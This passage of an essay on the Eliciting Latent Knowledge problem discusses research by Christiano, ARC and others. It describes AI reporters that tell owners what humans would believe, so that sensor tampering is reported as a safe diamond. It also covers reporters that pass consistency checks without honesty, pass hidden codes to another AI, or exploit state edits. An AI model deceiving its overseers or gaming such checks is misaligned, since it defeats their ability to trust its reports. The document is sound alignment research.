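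However, the simulator that passes the trusted-operator test doesn't have a fixed running time. It does the best inference it can in the human's net, and some inference problems are prohibitively hard. The predictor has to solve many of the same problems to predict the video, and the translator can reuse its solutions. The translator's speed advantage might keep growing as the AI gets larger.

If the operator who knows a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software combines three of them, there are 161,700 possible combinations. A simulator that starts from the video may have to search through a large share of these. A predictor that correctly predicted a clean-looking video has probably already identified the right three, so the translator can look them up. The operator also knows the answer, so the case can go into the training data.

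That still doesn't guarantee that training finds the translator. A modified simulator could read the three weaknesses from z and run ordinary human inference from there. It would be fast on this example but would still miss any attack that the human's net can't represent. Christiano and colleagues therefore require that the training data contain hard enough inference problems, and that direct translation save more time on that data than any other change to the simulator.

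Some hard problems give the translator no advantage. If a recorded video shows an encrypted message, the simulator can't work out what it says, but the predictor probably can't either, so z doesn't contain the answer. If the predictor imagines a future video instead, it can easily make up a message and then encrypt it, and the translator can read the original from z. But a person watching that imagined video can't label the answer.

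The main counterexample is that the training questions may not need hard inference. If people can label a case confidently from the video, they can do the inference it requires, and a simulator can do it with a similar amount of computation. The simulator can need more than that only if the labels come from another source, such as the operator.

Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the earlier ones, and they can't rule out that a clever dataset would give the translator a lasting advantage. They would also be happy with a weaker result, in which the winning reporter contains a working translator but sometimes uses other tricks. They think the hardest part is finding any task for which direct translation is useful.

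The impossibility theorem doesn't help settle this, because Friedl and colleagues assume that all agents make the best possible use of their models. Inference takes no time or computation in their framework, so one reporter can't be faster than another.

### Charging for the predictor's work

A time penalty can also cover the computation that the predictor did to produce whatever the reporter reads. The simulator needs the whole predicted video, which comes at the end of that computation, but the translator can answer before then. In the example of the fake screen that rips long after the theft, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, while the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip.

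Training also has to penalize the reporter for its own computation. Otherwise the reporter would read only the raw inputs, which the predictor does no computation to produce, and redo all the predictor's work.

Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this penalty as well. In it, a competent robber first rigs the camera to always show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. If the predictor infers the rigging after 100 units of computation and the theft after 500, the first 100 units are enough to establish that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either what is true or what people will believe needs only 100 units, while the direct translator needs 500. Training can favour this shortcut if it ever saves time during training.

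Some entrants in the competition that followed the report tried another way to limit what the reporter reads, allowing it only a small, fixed set of the predictor's internal values for each question. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center objects that the relevant values may have no fixed place. A predictor might keep a list of statements about the world in some internal language, where each statement's position depends on the order in which the predictor detected things. The reporter would then have to choose what to read as it goes along, and could take the robber shortcut again.

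### The Game of Life in full

All of this is rather loose, because nobody has written down the vault's physics. Christiano and colleagues therefore worked through the Game of Life, where one can write everything down. A live cell survives a step if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The blocks whose live cells the humans can count are 1,000 cells on a side, and the humans recognise seven kinds of object:

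| Object | Size in cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks at random | collisions between objects |
| Stable | varies | still | an active region turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | still | an active region decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | moves back and forth | an active region decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | flickers between these sizes | an active region decays into it on 1% of steps |
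| D | 5 | moves diagonally at speed 1 | an active region emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | moves along rows or columns at speed 2 | an active region emits it on 0.1% of steps |

This table is more or less all of human physics. It is enough to predict that a D at position (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) at step 34.

#### The code

The predictor assigns a probability to every history of the grid that obeys the rules, then conditions on the block counts observed so far. To predict, it samples a history from the resulting distribution and outputs the later counts in that history.

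Every question asks for the probability that a certain place contains a certain object at a certain time. To answer, the translator gets the object's pattern of cells from a function called convert_pattern and looks for that pattern in the predictor's cell histories. The simulator passes the block counts from each cell history to a function called human_inference, which discards every object history that doesn't fit those counts.

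Suppose only three cell histories are still possible. In the first, with probability 0.5, an otherwise empty block contains a two-by-two square, which is what an A really is. In the second, with probability 0.3, the block contains a motionless ring of four cells. In the third, with probability 0.2, the block is empty. When asked for the probability of an A, the translator answers 50%.

The simulator sees four motionless cells in both non-empty cases. In human terms, these could be an A or a "stable" region with four cells. If one stable region in twenty is that small, an A has weight 0.05 and a stable region has weight 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the probability of an A is 0.05 / 0.055, or about 91%. The simulator's answer is 0.8 × 0.91, or about 73%.

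The published code contains a few errors, but correcting them doesn't change the argument. The human_inference function begins by calling predictor_prior, which returns the predictor's probabilities for cell histories. Christiano and colleagues almost certainly meant human_prior, which they define just above and never use. As written, the line would make the humans reason about individual cells, which they know nothing about. The translator's last line also treats a single number as a table, and the simulator's loop uses two names for the same variable.

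#### Pattern size against object dynamics

To compare complexity, Christiano and colleagues assume that extracting counts and checking whether a history contains something are both simple. The translator's remaining complexity is then in the list of patterns in convert_pattern, and the simulator's is in the human prior, which is essentially the table of objects.

They then imagine that the objects people recognise consist of more and more cells. The list of patterns has to include every cell, so it grows in proportion to the objects' size. The rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, since even a huge spaceship (a pattern that travels across the grid) has one size, one speed and one rate at which it appears.

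To see where one reporter might become simpler than the other, suppose the translator needs 1,000 bits plus one bit for each cell of five patterns, and the simulator needs 10,000 bits plus enough to write down the five sizes. These figures are also invented.

| Cells per pattern | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,125 | 10,023 |
| 10,000 | 51,000 | 10,066 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,001,000 | 10,100 |

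The translator is simpler for the small patterns people know from the Game of Life, but the simulator becomes simpler once the patterns have more than about 1,800 cells. The breaker only needs to show that the order can reverse, and this example does.

But a pattern may have a much shorter description than a list of its cells. One could write "the smallest pattern that moves two cells every seven steps" and leave a program to find it. *Searching for Spaceships* (Eppstein, 2000) reports a program that found a new spaceship with this speed in a search space of 2¹²⁶ states. Such a description makes f shorter, but recovering the pattern from it takes a lot of computation.

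Christiano and colleagues propose something similar for reporters. Instead of defining a diamond in terms of quarks, the reporter would specify that a diamond is some rare arrangement of quarks that is hard, sparkles and occurs in the earth's mantle, then search for a function that fits these facts. The reporter could do this search once, before seeing any particular case. Excluding the simulator from the search is difficult because its answers about diamonds also fit what people believe about them. The Alignment Research Center later returned to the Game of Life and tried a different approach, identifying gliders (the real pattern behind D) by searching for the "reason" for correlations in a model's output.

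#### Running time in the Game of Life

Running times compare in the same way. The time to match a pattern grows in proportion to the pattern's size. Christiano and colleagues assume that if objects are larger, people also see the world in larger blocks, so the time to check an object history against the counts grows more slowly.

This leaves out computation time. Getting the count for one block requires adding up a million cells, which takes far longer than looking for a five-cell glider in one place. The simulator can skip this addition only if it can reuse counts the predictor has already computed.

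The code also tries every possible object history. Even if an active region could only grow or shrink at each step, it would have 2¹⁰⁰ histories over a hundred steps, or about 10³⁰. Checking them one by one would take longer than matching a pattern of a billion billion cells. The simulator can be faster at any realistic size only if it uses a much better inference method than the code does. Such methods exist for some nets, so the conclusion may well be right, but it depends on both how easy human inference is and how large the patterns are.

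#### Mark Xu's earlier version

Mark Xu had already tried a similar example in *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*. In it, humans see cell counts for squares 10⁷ cells on a side, once every 10⁸ steps. They divide the world into still life, gliders and "soup", which changes unpredictably. Soup that kept its cell count constant would look like still life to them. Xu imagines them protecting a glider with thick walls of still life, while an adversary turns part of a wall into this kind of soup. A model that answers from the counts will report that the wall is intact.

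Xu's argument about complexity is more pessimistic than the later one. Xu assumes the model must learn the real rules to make predictions and the human rules to answer questions. Once it has both, a simulator needs only a few extra bits to go through the observations, while a direct translator still has to learn the correct translation. Under these assumptions, the simulator is simpler even when the patterns are fairly small.

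The translator in the later code never uses the human rules, so they don't add to its complexity. The right way to count complexity depends on whether the model needs the human rules anyway. A model of a grid without people might not need them, but a predictor of our own world would need at least some of them.

### Training reporters in small steps

Several entrants in the competition proposed a way to keep the translator even when it is the more complex reporter. They would train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and a reporter for every predictor. Training would penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. Suppose the simulator takes 10,000 bits, and each new predictor adds 1,000 bits to the translator. After twenty steps the translator is twice as long as the simulator. But at every step, updating the translator takes 1,000 bits and switching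 to the simulator takes 10,000, so training should never switch.

The Alignment Research Center replies that predictors may not change in small steps. For example, a predictor that models the Game of Life by following cells might begin to use a second method, following gliders and other objects, by averaging it in with a very low weight. Its predictions would hardly change, but the translator would suddenly need a new part for the second method. If that part is more complex than the simulator, training will add the simulator instead. The resulting reporter would be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and would simulate a human for the rest.

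A predictor that uses both methods might need an internal translation between them, for example to turn a glider into cells when it has to simulate a collision in detail. The reporter could perhaps build on that translation. The Alignment Research Center thinks a breaker could assume that no such translation exists, since the predictor might improve more by using the same bits for the new method until it no longer needed the old one.

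### Objections to the growth argument

The growth argument says that the translator gets more complex as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays the same. One reader of the report questioned whether the simulator would stay the same. The simulated human is supposed to have learned as much as possible from AI assistants within a computing budget. A larger predictor comes with a larger budget, so this human should know more, and the simulator should grow too.

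Christiano agreed, but thought the point helped more with running time than with complexity. There may be a limit to how complicated a picture of the world people can reach by doing science, however much help they have. The assistants would also probably share most of their parameters with the predictor, so a simulator of assisted humans might add little complexity beyond what the predictor already contains. Running time isn't limited in the same way, because people can spend far more computation on each example than the model can, if a modest number of careful examples is enough to rule out bad reporters.

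Another critic objected to the claim that translation can be arbitrarily complex. A training method searches only among reporters up to some size, so if the translator has no maximum size, no method is guaranteed to find it. Christiano answered that the translator has no maximum size only because the predictor has none. The translator might always have 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, for example, and training both would then take little more compute than training the predictor alone.

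This answer rests on an informal definition, by which the predictor knows something only if it uses it to lower its loss. The reporter should then need no more than the relevant parts of the predictor, plus an amount that depends on the human's net:

K(f) ≤ K(predictor) + a constant for the human's net

Christiano hoped this was true but did not prove it. The constant can be large, so the bound is consistent with the report's remark that the worst cases are those where the translation is more complex than the original predictor.

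Even if the bound holds, it shows only that training could reach the translator. If the predictor takes 10¹² bits, the translator 0.1% of that, or 10⁹ bits, and the simulator 10⁸ bits, the translator is small compared with the predictor but ten times larger than the simulator. A complexity penalty would still favor the simulator.

The definition of knowledge also excludes some things an owner would like to ask about. Once a fake screen covers the camera, what happens behind it may not affect the video. If it doesn't, then by this definition the predictor doesn't know whether the diamond is still there, even if one of its nodes represents the diamond. The screen does affect the video, so the predictor still knows about the tampering, and the owner could reject the plan for that reason alone.

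#### Bounding the cost of one question

A later attempt to limit the complexity of translation scores one question at a time. The score is the length of a program that answers the question correctly in every situation, plus the base-2 logarithm of the program's running time. A program of length 6 that runs for 8 steps gives a score of 6 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound, because another program may give a lower score.

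A reporter can answer a harder question by splitting it into simpler ones and combining the programs that answer them. To tell whether the diamond is in the vault, for example, it can locate the diamond, locate the vault's walls and compare the two. If these three programs have lengths 20, 10 and 5 and take 900, 100 and 24 steps, the combined program's score is at most 35 + log₂ 1,024 = 45.

The method gives a bound for any finite list of questions, but not for all questions together, because there is always a harder question. A short list might be enough for the vault. But the calculation assumes that the reporter can read the relevant facts directly from the predictor. In the hard cases, the predictor has no node for the diamond or the walls. The reporter has to recover them from voltages or from something stranger, and the bound leaves out the computation this takes, which is the computation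 of f.

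## Tests that look beyond single answers

The human simulator mixes the two nets. This may not show in any one answer, but it should affect how its answers vary across many inputs and how they change when someone alters z. Several proposals test for these effects, which might reveal a difference that penalties on complexity and running time miss.

### Rewarding answers that depend on z

Since the simulator can't distinguish settings of z that produce the same video, one could reward reporters whose answers change when z changes, or whose answers are hard to predict from the video. This reward needs no labels, so training could apply it even to plans nobody understands.

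The Alignment Research Center replied with the random-seed reporter mentioned earlier, which uses z only as a source of randomness to choose among the worlds the human would consider possible. This reporter is also much simpler and faster than the translator wherever the human simulator is.

In the numerical vault, after the exotic action and a good video, the probability that the diamond is gone is 0.11% in the human's net. The random-seed reporter therefore answers "gone" for about one draw in 900, and the diamond is no more likely to be missing in those draws than in the others. Rewarding unpredictability more strongly makes the problem worse, because it favors random guessing over the translator. The translator answers "gone" for 85.9% of draws, so each answer carries about 0.59 bits of uncertainty, while a reporter that chose "gone" or "present" with equal probability would have a full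 bit per answer.

Many entrants in the competition instead proposed rewarding variation in the reporter's answers only when it helped a second AI work out the predictor's internal values, so the reporter would get no reward for noise. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could still pass information to the second AI in code, through its answers to questions the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The center gave prizes to versions that blocked the simplest codes, because it could defeat those versions only by making a further pessimistic assumption.

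Sam Marks, another prizewinner, started from the idea that answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen that takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and this time halves with each new attempt. By the tenth attempt, the screen takes about two milliseconds and goes up between two frames. The translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes z but may describe a very different world, so the translator's answers would also change sharply.

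### The strange correlations

Christiano and colleagues give an example where a simulator's answers look reasonable individually but odd when taken together. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Over some range of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that the theft doesn't show.

Let X be a feature of the action sequence, such as the repeated memory reads in the numerical vault. The predictor has learned that X can corrupt the camera, and gives tampering a probability of 49% when X is present. The human can recognise X but doesn't know what it does, so they leave the probability of tampering at 1%. Both give a successful defence a probability of 1%. For simplicity, suppose both nets treat tampering and defence as independent given X.

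Write T for tampering, D for a diamond that really is safe, and L for a video in which the diamond looks safe. L happens whenever T or D does, so

P_P(L | X) = 0.49 + 0.01 − 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.4951

P_H(L | X) = 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0199

The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities. It gives T 49%, D 1%, and both together 0.49 × 0.01, or 0.49%.

The simulator gets the frequency of good-looking videos from the predictor, but explains them with the human's net:

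P(T and D | X) = P_P(L | X) × P_H(T and D | X, L) = 0.4951 × (0.0001 / 0.0199) = 0.0025

The same calculation for T alone, or for D alone, gives 0.4951 × (0.01 / 0.0199), or 24.9%.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0.25% | 6.2% |

Christiano and colleagues give the simulator's chance of both as 0.5%. That is the probability given that the diamond looks safe (0.0001 / 0.0199), and they seem to have left out the factor of 0.4951. Including it makes the contrast with 6.2% slightly stronger.

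The human thinks that a good-looking video needs an explanation, and that either event would be enough. The predictor gives such videos a much higher probability than the human does, so the simulator has many more of them to explain, and it almost always reports just one of the two events. Let k be the ratio P_P(L | X) / P_H(L | X), here about 25. The simulator multiplies the human's probability for each event by k, and does the same to their probability for both events together. For the events to stay independent, it would have to multiply the probability of both by k². The simulator therefore reports both events together k times too rarely. If the human overestimated how often the diamond would look safe, k would be below 1 and the simulator would report both events together too often.

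To run the test, we sample many inputs with X, draw z for each, and ask the reporter whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. With 200 such inputs, we would expect about twelve cases of both events if they were independent, while the simulator would report at most one in a typical run. From the counts, we can also tell whether the human's expectations about L were too low or too high, and so which kind of correlation to penalise. But somebody has to think of testing X, and Christiano and colleagues warn that even noticing it might take a lot of work.

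A real vault might have the resources to tamper or to defend but not both, in which case an honest reporter would also show a negative correlation. If the two events can never happen together, the correlation coefficient is about −0.10 for the translator and −0.33 for the simulator. Christiano and colleagues claim that the simulator's correlation is always more negative than the translator's when the human underestimates L. This is a little too strong, because if the predictor is certain that exactly one of the two events will happen, the translator's correlation is −1, the lowest possible value.

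### Passing the checks without being honest

A reporter that faces such checks has to keep its answers consistent across inputs without information about which ones people will compare. Christiano and colleagues liken this to a result in complexity theory. A single prover trying to convince a weak checker can work out the most convincing thing to say. Two provers who can't communicate have a harder time, because neither knows what the checker asked the other, and honesty is their best strategy on a much broader class of problems. Perhaps answering honestly would likewise be the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent.

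They nevertheless suspect that a reporter can always pass the checks without being honest. If it couldn't, the checks alone would determine the truth, but choosing between several consistent stories usually seems to require something more, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before. A dishonest reporter might even look more consistent than the translator, since the human's expectations contain errors and the translator doesn't adjust its answers to fit them.

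The difficulty of passing the checks depends mostly on the human's net, so with a large enough predictor, passing them could be easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may well give the translator a large advantage. I think the correlation example supports that caution, because its test catches a reporter that treats each input separately but gives little evidence about one trained to pass that test.

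### Questions about altered worlds

Abram Demski won a prize for a test that edits the predictor's state. It goes roughly like this:

1. Someone picks an ordinary case where the diamond is safe and asks the reporter some questions.
2. They specify a different answer, for example that a thief has taken the diamond although the video looks the same.
3. A search finds the smallest change to z that makes the reporter give this answer.
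4. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed values.
5. The reporter, with no record of the edit, answers further questions, and the person checks whether the answers are plausible.

The person knows the diamond is gone because they asked for a world in which it was. Unlike the trusted operator in the earlier strategy, they don't have to know how the theft worked. A strict human simulator fails at step 3, since changing z can't change its answer if b, a and v stay the same. If the search changes the video and the simulator answers from the new video, its answers may not fit the world the person specified.

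The Alignment Research Center had two objections. The predictor may not store facts in fixed places, which would make the edit hard to carry out. The reporter could also learn to recognise an edited state and use the edit as a signal of which world its answers should describe. That signal could be a smaller change than representing a realistic theft with all its consequences, and the search for the smallest change would then select it.

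### Making the predictor think in human terms

Another proposal makes translation part of the prediction task. The predictor does part of its computation, translates its current state for an AI that does inference in the human's net, then takes back the result and finishes the forecast. In a thirty-step computation, for example, the predictor might do the first ten and last ten steps, and the AI using the human's net the middle ten. When the forecast is complete, the same translation maps the predictor's final state into the human's net, where the reporter reads the answers.

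Human simulation is a poor use of the middle ten steps, because the predictor would have to forecast the video before it could work out what a human would believe about it, and by then it wouldn't need help with the forecast. An honest translation could save it some work. Varying the length and timing of the human part would make it harder for the predictor to translate honestly while computing its forecast and then simulate a human when reporting.

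But honest translation may not be the most useful way to use the human's net. The Alignment Research Center imagines a predictor that needs the result of some calculation. The predictor could describe a made-up world where a computer in the corner runs that calculation and the output determines what happens next. The human's net would then do the calculation for the predictor, but the description would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

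In a second counterexample, closer to ordinary prediction, the predictor could give the human's net accurate footage from several imaginary extra cameras. This footage would help with the forecast and lead to correct answers in the training cases, but a clever enough theft might fool the imaginary cameras too, so the owner would again be relying on added sensors to protect the diamond.

### Why a reporter is consistent

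These tests are all based on what a reporter answers, but Christiano and colleagues were more excited about examining why its answers are consistent with each other. People expect, for instance, that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. A successful predictor must have some internal structure that produces this regularity. The direct translator's answers are consistent because they expose that structure, whereas the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that fits both the video and human expectations.

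They think of a reason as a way to verify that the answers will probably be consistent. The least informative reason is "just because", which means running the whole computation on many inputs and seeing that the answers fit. A much shorter reason might exist if one neuron represented the diamond's presence at ten minutes, another its presence at eleven, and a large weight connected them.

Training could then prefer reporters with simpler reasons, or ones whose consistency comes from facts about the predictor. A third option uses Bayesian reasoning. Let M be the hypothesis that the human and the predictor are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter matches up their models correctly. Then, for a reason r,

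odds of M after seeing r = prior odds of M × P(r | M) / P(r | random reporter)

Suppose the prior odds of M are one to a million, and r is a billion times more likely under M than for a random reporter. The odds then become a thousand to one in favour of M. A human simulator shouldn't get this boost. Its inference procedure would make the answers consistent whether or not M was true, so their consistency is little evidence for M. Christiano and colleagues admit that the approach is vague and that they have no good account of what a reason is.

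### Looking for the normal reason

Over the following year, this became almost all of ARC's work on ELK. Christiano set out the new version in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. The method is to take a set of cases where the diamond appears on camera because it really is there, and explain, in terms of the model's weights and typical inputs, why the model predicts such videos. The next step is to check whether the same explanation still applies for a new plan.

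In a detailed physical model, the normal explanation for why the picture stays the same might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still looks the same, but this explanation no longer applies. It wouldn't apply to an atom-for-atom replica either, because it relies on the atoms staying in place under small disturbances, and the swap is a large one.

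ARC also tried the idea on the Game of Life. Two sensors, A and B, sit 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each reports a live cell on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. The actual rate is 0.01%, because gliders travel diagonally at one cell every four steps. A rough argument that includes gliders gives a rate of 0.004%, which is still too low but is 40 times the rate expected under independence. To classify a new case, one checks whether the events in the argument happened, namely that a glider formed and nothing got in its way.

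A good explanation of the diamond videos may include some tampering if the model assigns tampering a small probability. The Alignment Research Center deals with this by choosing a number ε larger than the total share of bad reasons in the training cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the good videos might be the complete set of good reasons. The method rejects a new plan if even one such set fails to explain the plan's video.

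Suppose, with invented figures, that the diamond appears in 98.9% of good videos because nobody tried to steal it, in 1% because the vault stopped a robber, and in 0.1% because of tampering. Let ε, the share an explanation may leave out, be 0.2%. An explanation without tampering still covers 99.9% of the videos, so the method rejects plans that rely on tampering. An explanation without the vault's defence would cover only 99%, which is too little, so the method accepts plans that stop robbers. But if robberies were rarer in training and the defence accounted for only 0.05%, the method would reject plans that rely on the defence as well as those that rely on tampering.

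This is a serious problem for an owner who wants the AI to come up with new defences. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a new defence works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there, just as they do when nobody tries to steal it. When a robber tampers with both, their agreement has a different cause. The method would therefore look for the last common cause of the two readings and accept a new plan if that cause is still the diamond's presence. Whether this works depends on how one defines an explanation and divides it into parts, so ARC put this step aside until it had better answers.

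### The search for explanations

ARC's attempt to define a "mechanistic anomaly" uses heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating things as independent until someone points out a connection. The glider argument is a simple example. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu discussed the hope that a formal theory of such arguments would make a mathematical definition possible.

Other researchers tried anomaly detection without waiting for the theory. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a 2025 study, trained detectors on the internal features of language models that behave differently in certain constructed situations. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none did so on all of them. They flag unusual internal features and don't check whether an explanation still applies, as ARC's version would, so their mixed results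 are weak evidence about whether that version could work.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) narrowed its goal. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a programme to understand a network's outputs better than is possible by running it on random inputs. The programme is based on the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that for any architecture, some method that uses the network's internal structure can estimate its average behaviour at least as well as sampling does, on average across random networks with that architecture.

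The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference by estimating what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 at random and 520 do. Sampling gives 52%. A mechanistic estimate starts at 50%, because we know of no reason for a bias, and adjusts only for the numbers checked, which gives about 50.000002%. This estimate does not rely on the assumption that the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones. The same assumption fails when an owner trusts a reporter on the exotic plan because it was right about the routine ones.

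By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a method of this kind that beats sampling for one simple type of network, averaged over random weights. Trained networks are harder, because training builds in structure that an estimate for random weights would miss. ARC plans to record this structure as it forms, use it to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, and train the model to lower that estimate. Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". ARC says nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

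To estimate how often a plan for the vault produces a good video without a diamond, we first have to specify which values of z count as having no diamond, which is what the translation map f is for. Anomaly detection was supposed to avoid this step by identifying the normal cause of the videos.

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its work in *Returning to ARC* (2026) as resting on two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training them. He thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still believes that explanations would help define training losses in terms of what causes the observations, but ARC has spent little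 time on this recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding the explanations at all.

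## Whether a correct translation exists and whether it is unique

The penalties and tests in the last two sections are all ways to find a correct translation map f, assuming that one exists. This assumption is harmless when the aim is to refute training methods, but an owner who wants to rely on a reporter needs "the diamond is in the vault" to have a counterpart among the predictor's values, and preferably only one.

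### Kinds of ontology mismatch

The mismatch is easiest to picture when the AI models physics in finer detail than people do. People might model the world as rigid bodies, simple fluids and some complicated stuff they don't quite understand, while the AI models it as atoms moving through empty space. The positions of all the atoms determine the location of the diamond, so f exists even if it takes a long time to write down. Christiano and colleagues use such cases as simplified examples but don't expect them to be common. If one did occur, they think ordinary science would have an unusually good chance of keeping up with gradient descent, because people could trace how the new structures implement the old ones.

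The AI's variables might instead be higher-level than ours, as in the earlier example of forecasts based on memes and sociology, which don't determine what one person believes. Such an AI should still be good at predicting what that person says, so it would have the information needed for a human simulator even where it lacks the information needed for a translation.

Messy mismatches, which worry Christiano and colleagues most, fit neither description. The predictor might mix beliefs about particular objects with rules of thumb about how to think, or reason directly from tangled correlations with no hierarchy. They admit that such cases are hard to describe, because the worry is about models we have no language for, so they point to large language models instead. Researchers can recognise some of the structures inside these models but cannot recognise many others. The unrecognised structures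 may be human concepts that nobody has located yet, or they may have no short explanation. Christiano and colleagues think these structures could become harder to understand as models pass human ability.

### Matching two models by their behaviour

One can look for f without understanding the predictor's variables by comparing how the two models behave. De Blanc (2011) proposed this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* for an agent that has a goal defined in one model of the world and then replaces that model with a better one.

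De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the model takes in an action, moves to a new hidden state and emits an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each state. The index 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The task is to find a map φ, possibly probabilistic, from new states to old ones, so that the agent can value a new state using the corresponding old state. In the vault example, φ would be f.

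De Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, and wants the pair to satisfy, as nearly as possible,

ψ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ ψ ≈ T₀ˣ

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ ψ ≈ A₀

The first condition means that one can predict a step in the new model by translating to the old model, taking the step there and translating back. When this works in both directions, each model can simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. De Blanc adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two sides and chooses φ and ψ to minimise the total. (The printed formula has an extra map in the observation terms, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. The conditions above follow the paper's description in words.)

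In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs of a simple search mapped the new end cells to the old end cells and the new fourth cell to the old third cell, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. Under this mapping, the agent still wants to stand at the right end, which is the desired result.

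This goal is unusually easy to carry over because the agent sees something at the right end that it sees nowhere else, so the observation condition is almost enough to determine the translation. The condition doesn't help in this way when a fake image hides the fact that the diamond is missing.

In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, someone has tampered with the sensors in state X so that the world looks to people like state Y. Choosing the closest match in behaviour translates X as Y, when the translation should be "a situation where the sensors look like Y".

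Some invented numbers show how this works under de Blanc's criterion. The only action is to wait. The owner's model has three states:

- "Safe" shows a diamond forever.
- "Gone" shows an empty pedestal forever.
- "Tampered" has no diamond but shows one. The owner expects fakes to be crude, so at each step this state has a 10% chance of turning into "gone".

The predictor's model has these three states and a fourth, a fake that never fails.

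| Where φ sends the perfect fake | Total error with the best ψ |
|---|---|
| "Safe" | 2.00 bits |
| "Tampered" | 2.08 bits |

The criterion picks "safe", because a fake that never fails behaves more like a real diamond than like the owner's idea of a fake. The margin is narrow. De Blanc's criterion also penalizes merging two states into one, since the merged state doesn't determine which of the two ψ should return to. Christiano and colleagues' brief note omits this penalty.

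Giving the owner a fourth state, for a fake that never fails, doesn't fix the method. The honest map now has zero error, but so does a map that labels the stolen diamond safe and the safe one stolen. A diamond stays visible forever in both cases, and de Blanc deliberately uses only structure to choose between maps.

The counterexample works only if nothing the owner might do would expose the fake. If walking into the room and touching the pedestal gave different results in the two states, bisimulation would separate them. Under the Alignment Research Center's contest rules, the breaker may assume that no later action reveals anything, for instance because the camera and actuators are now connected to a convincing simulation instead of the world. De Blanc offered the method as an ad hoc first attempt for small models and hoped that others would improve on it.

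### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent has a goal defined over the states of a model it no longer believes. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values have the same form. He models a person as an agent who reasons with a Bayes net and chooses actions to maximise expected utility. Most of the variables in the net are things the person infers, such as trees, cars and other people, and hardly any are raw sense data. The person's utility depends on the inferred variables. A person can want a stranger to be happy without ever finding out whether they are, or even knowing that the stranger exists.

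Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one, a genocide is taking place in a country that few of the pictures show, and the person doesn't notice. In another, the news has photographs of mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that the person prefers unreported genocides to reported ones. The vault's original search makes the same mistake because it ranks plans by how good their videos look.

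Asking people to rank actions instead does not remove the difficulty, because they would have to predict the consequences with their own model. Some actions are missing from that model, as genetic engineering was from the models of premodern thinkers.

An AI can't always serve a person's values by optimising what is really the case, because people can care about things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to think that they are, but there are no ghosts whose happiness the AI could look up. The pointers problem is to define what it means for the latent variables in a person's model to correspond to functions of variables in the world or in another model, and to find which functions and variables those are, if any. An AI that adopts the person's model will predict badly, but if it keeps its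 own, the things people care about may not be defined in it.

Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same problem as theirs. The problem also shows that f may exist for some of the owner's nodes and not for others. Wentworth thinks it exists for "tree". Trees form a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tells you something about the next. Even an alien with a completely different model could notice this pattern because it helps with prediction.

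### Natural latents

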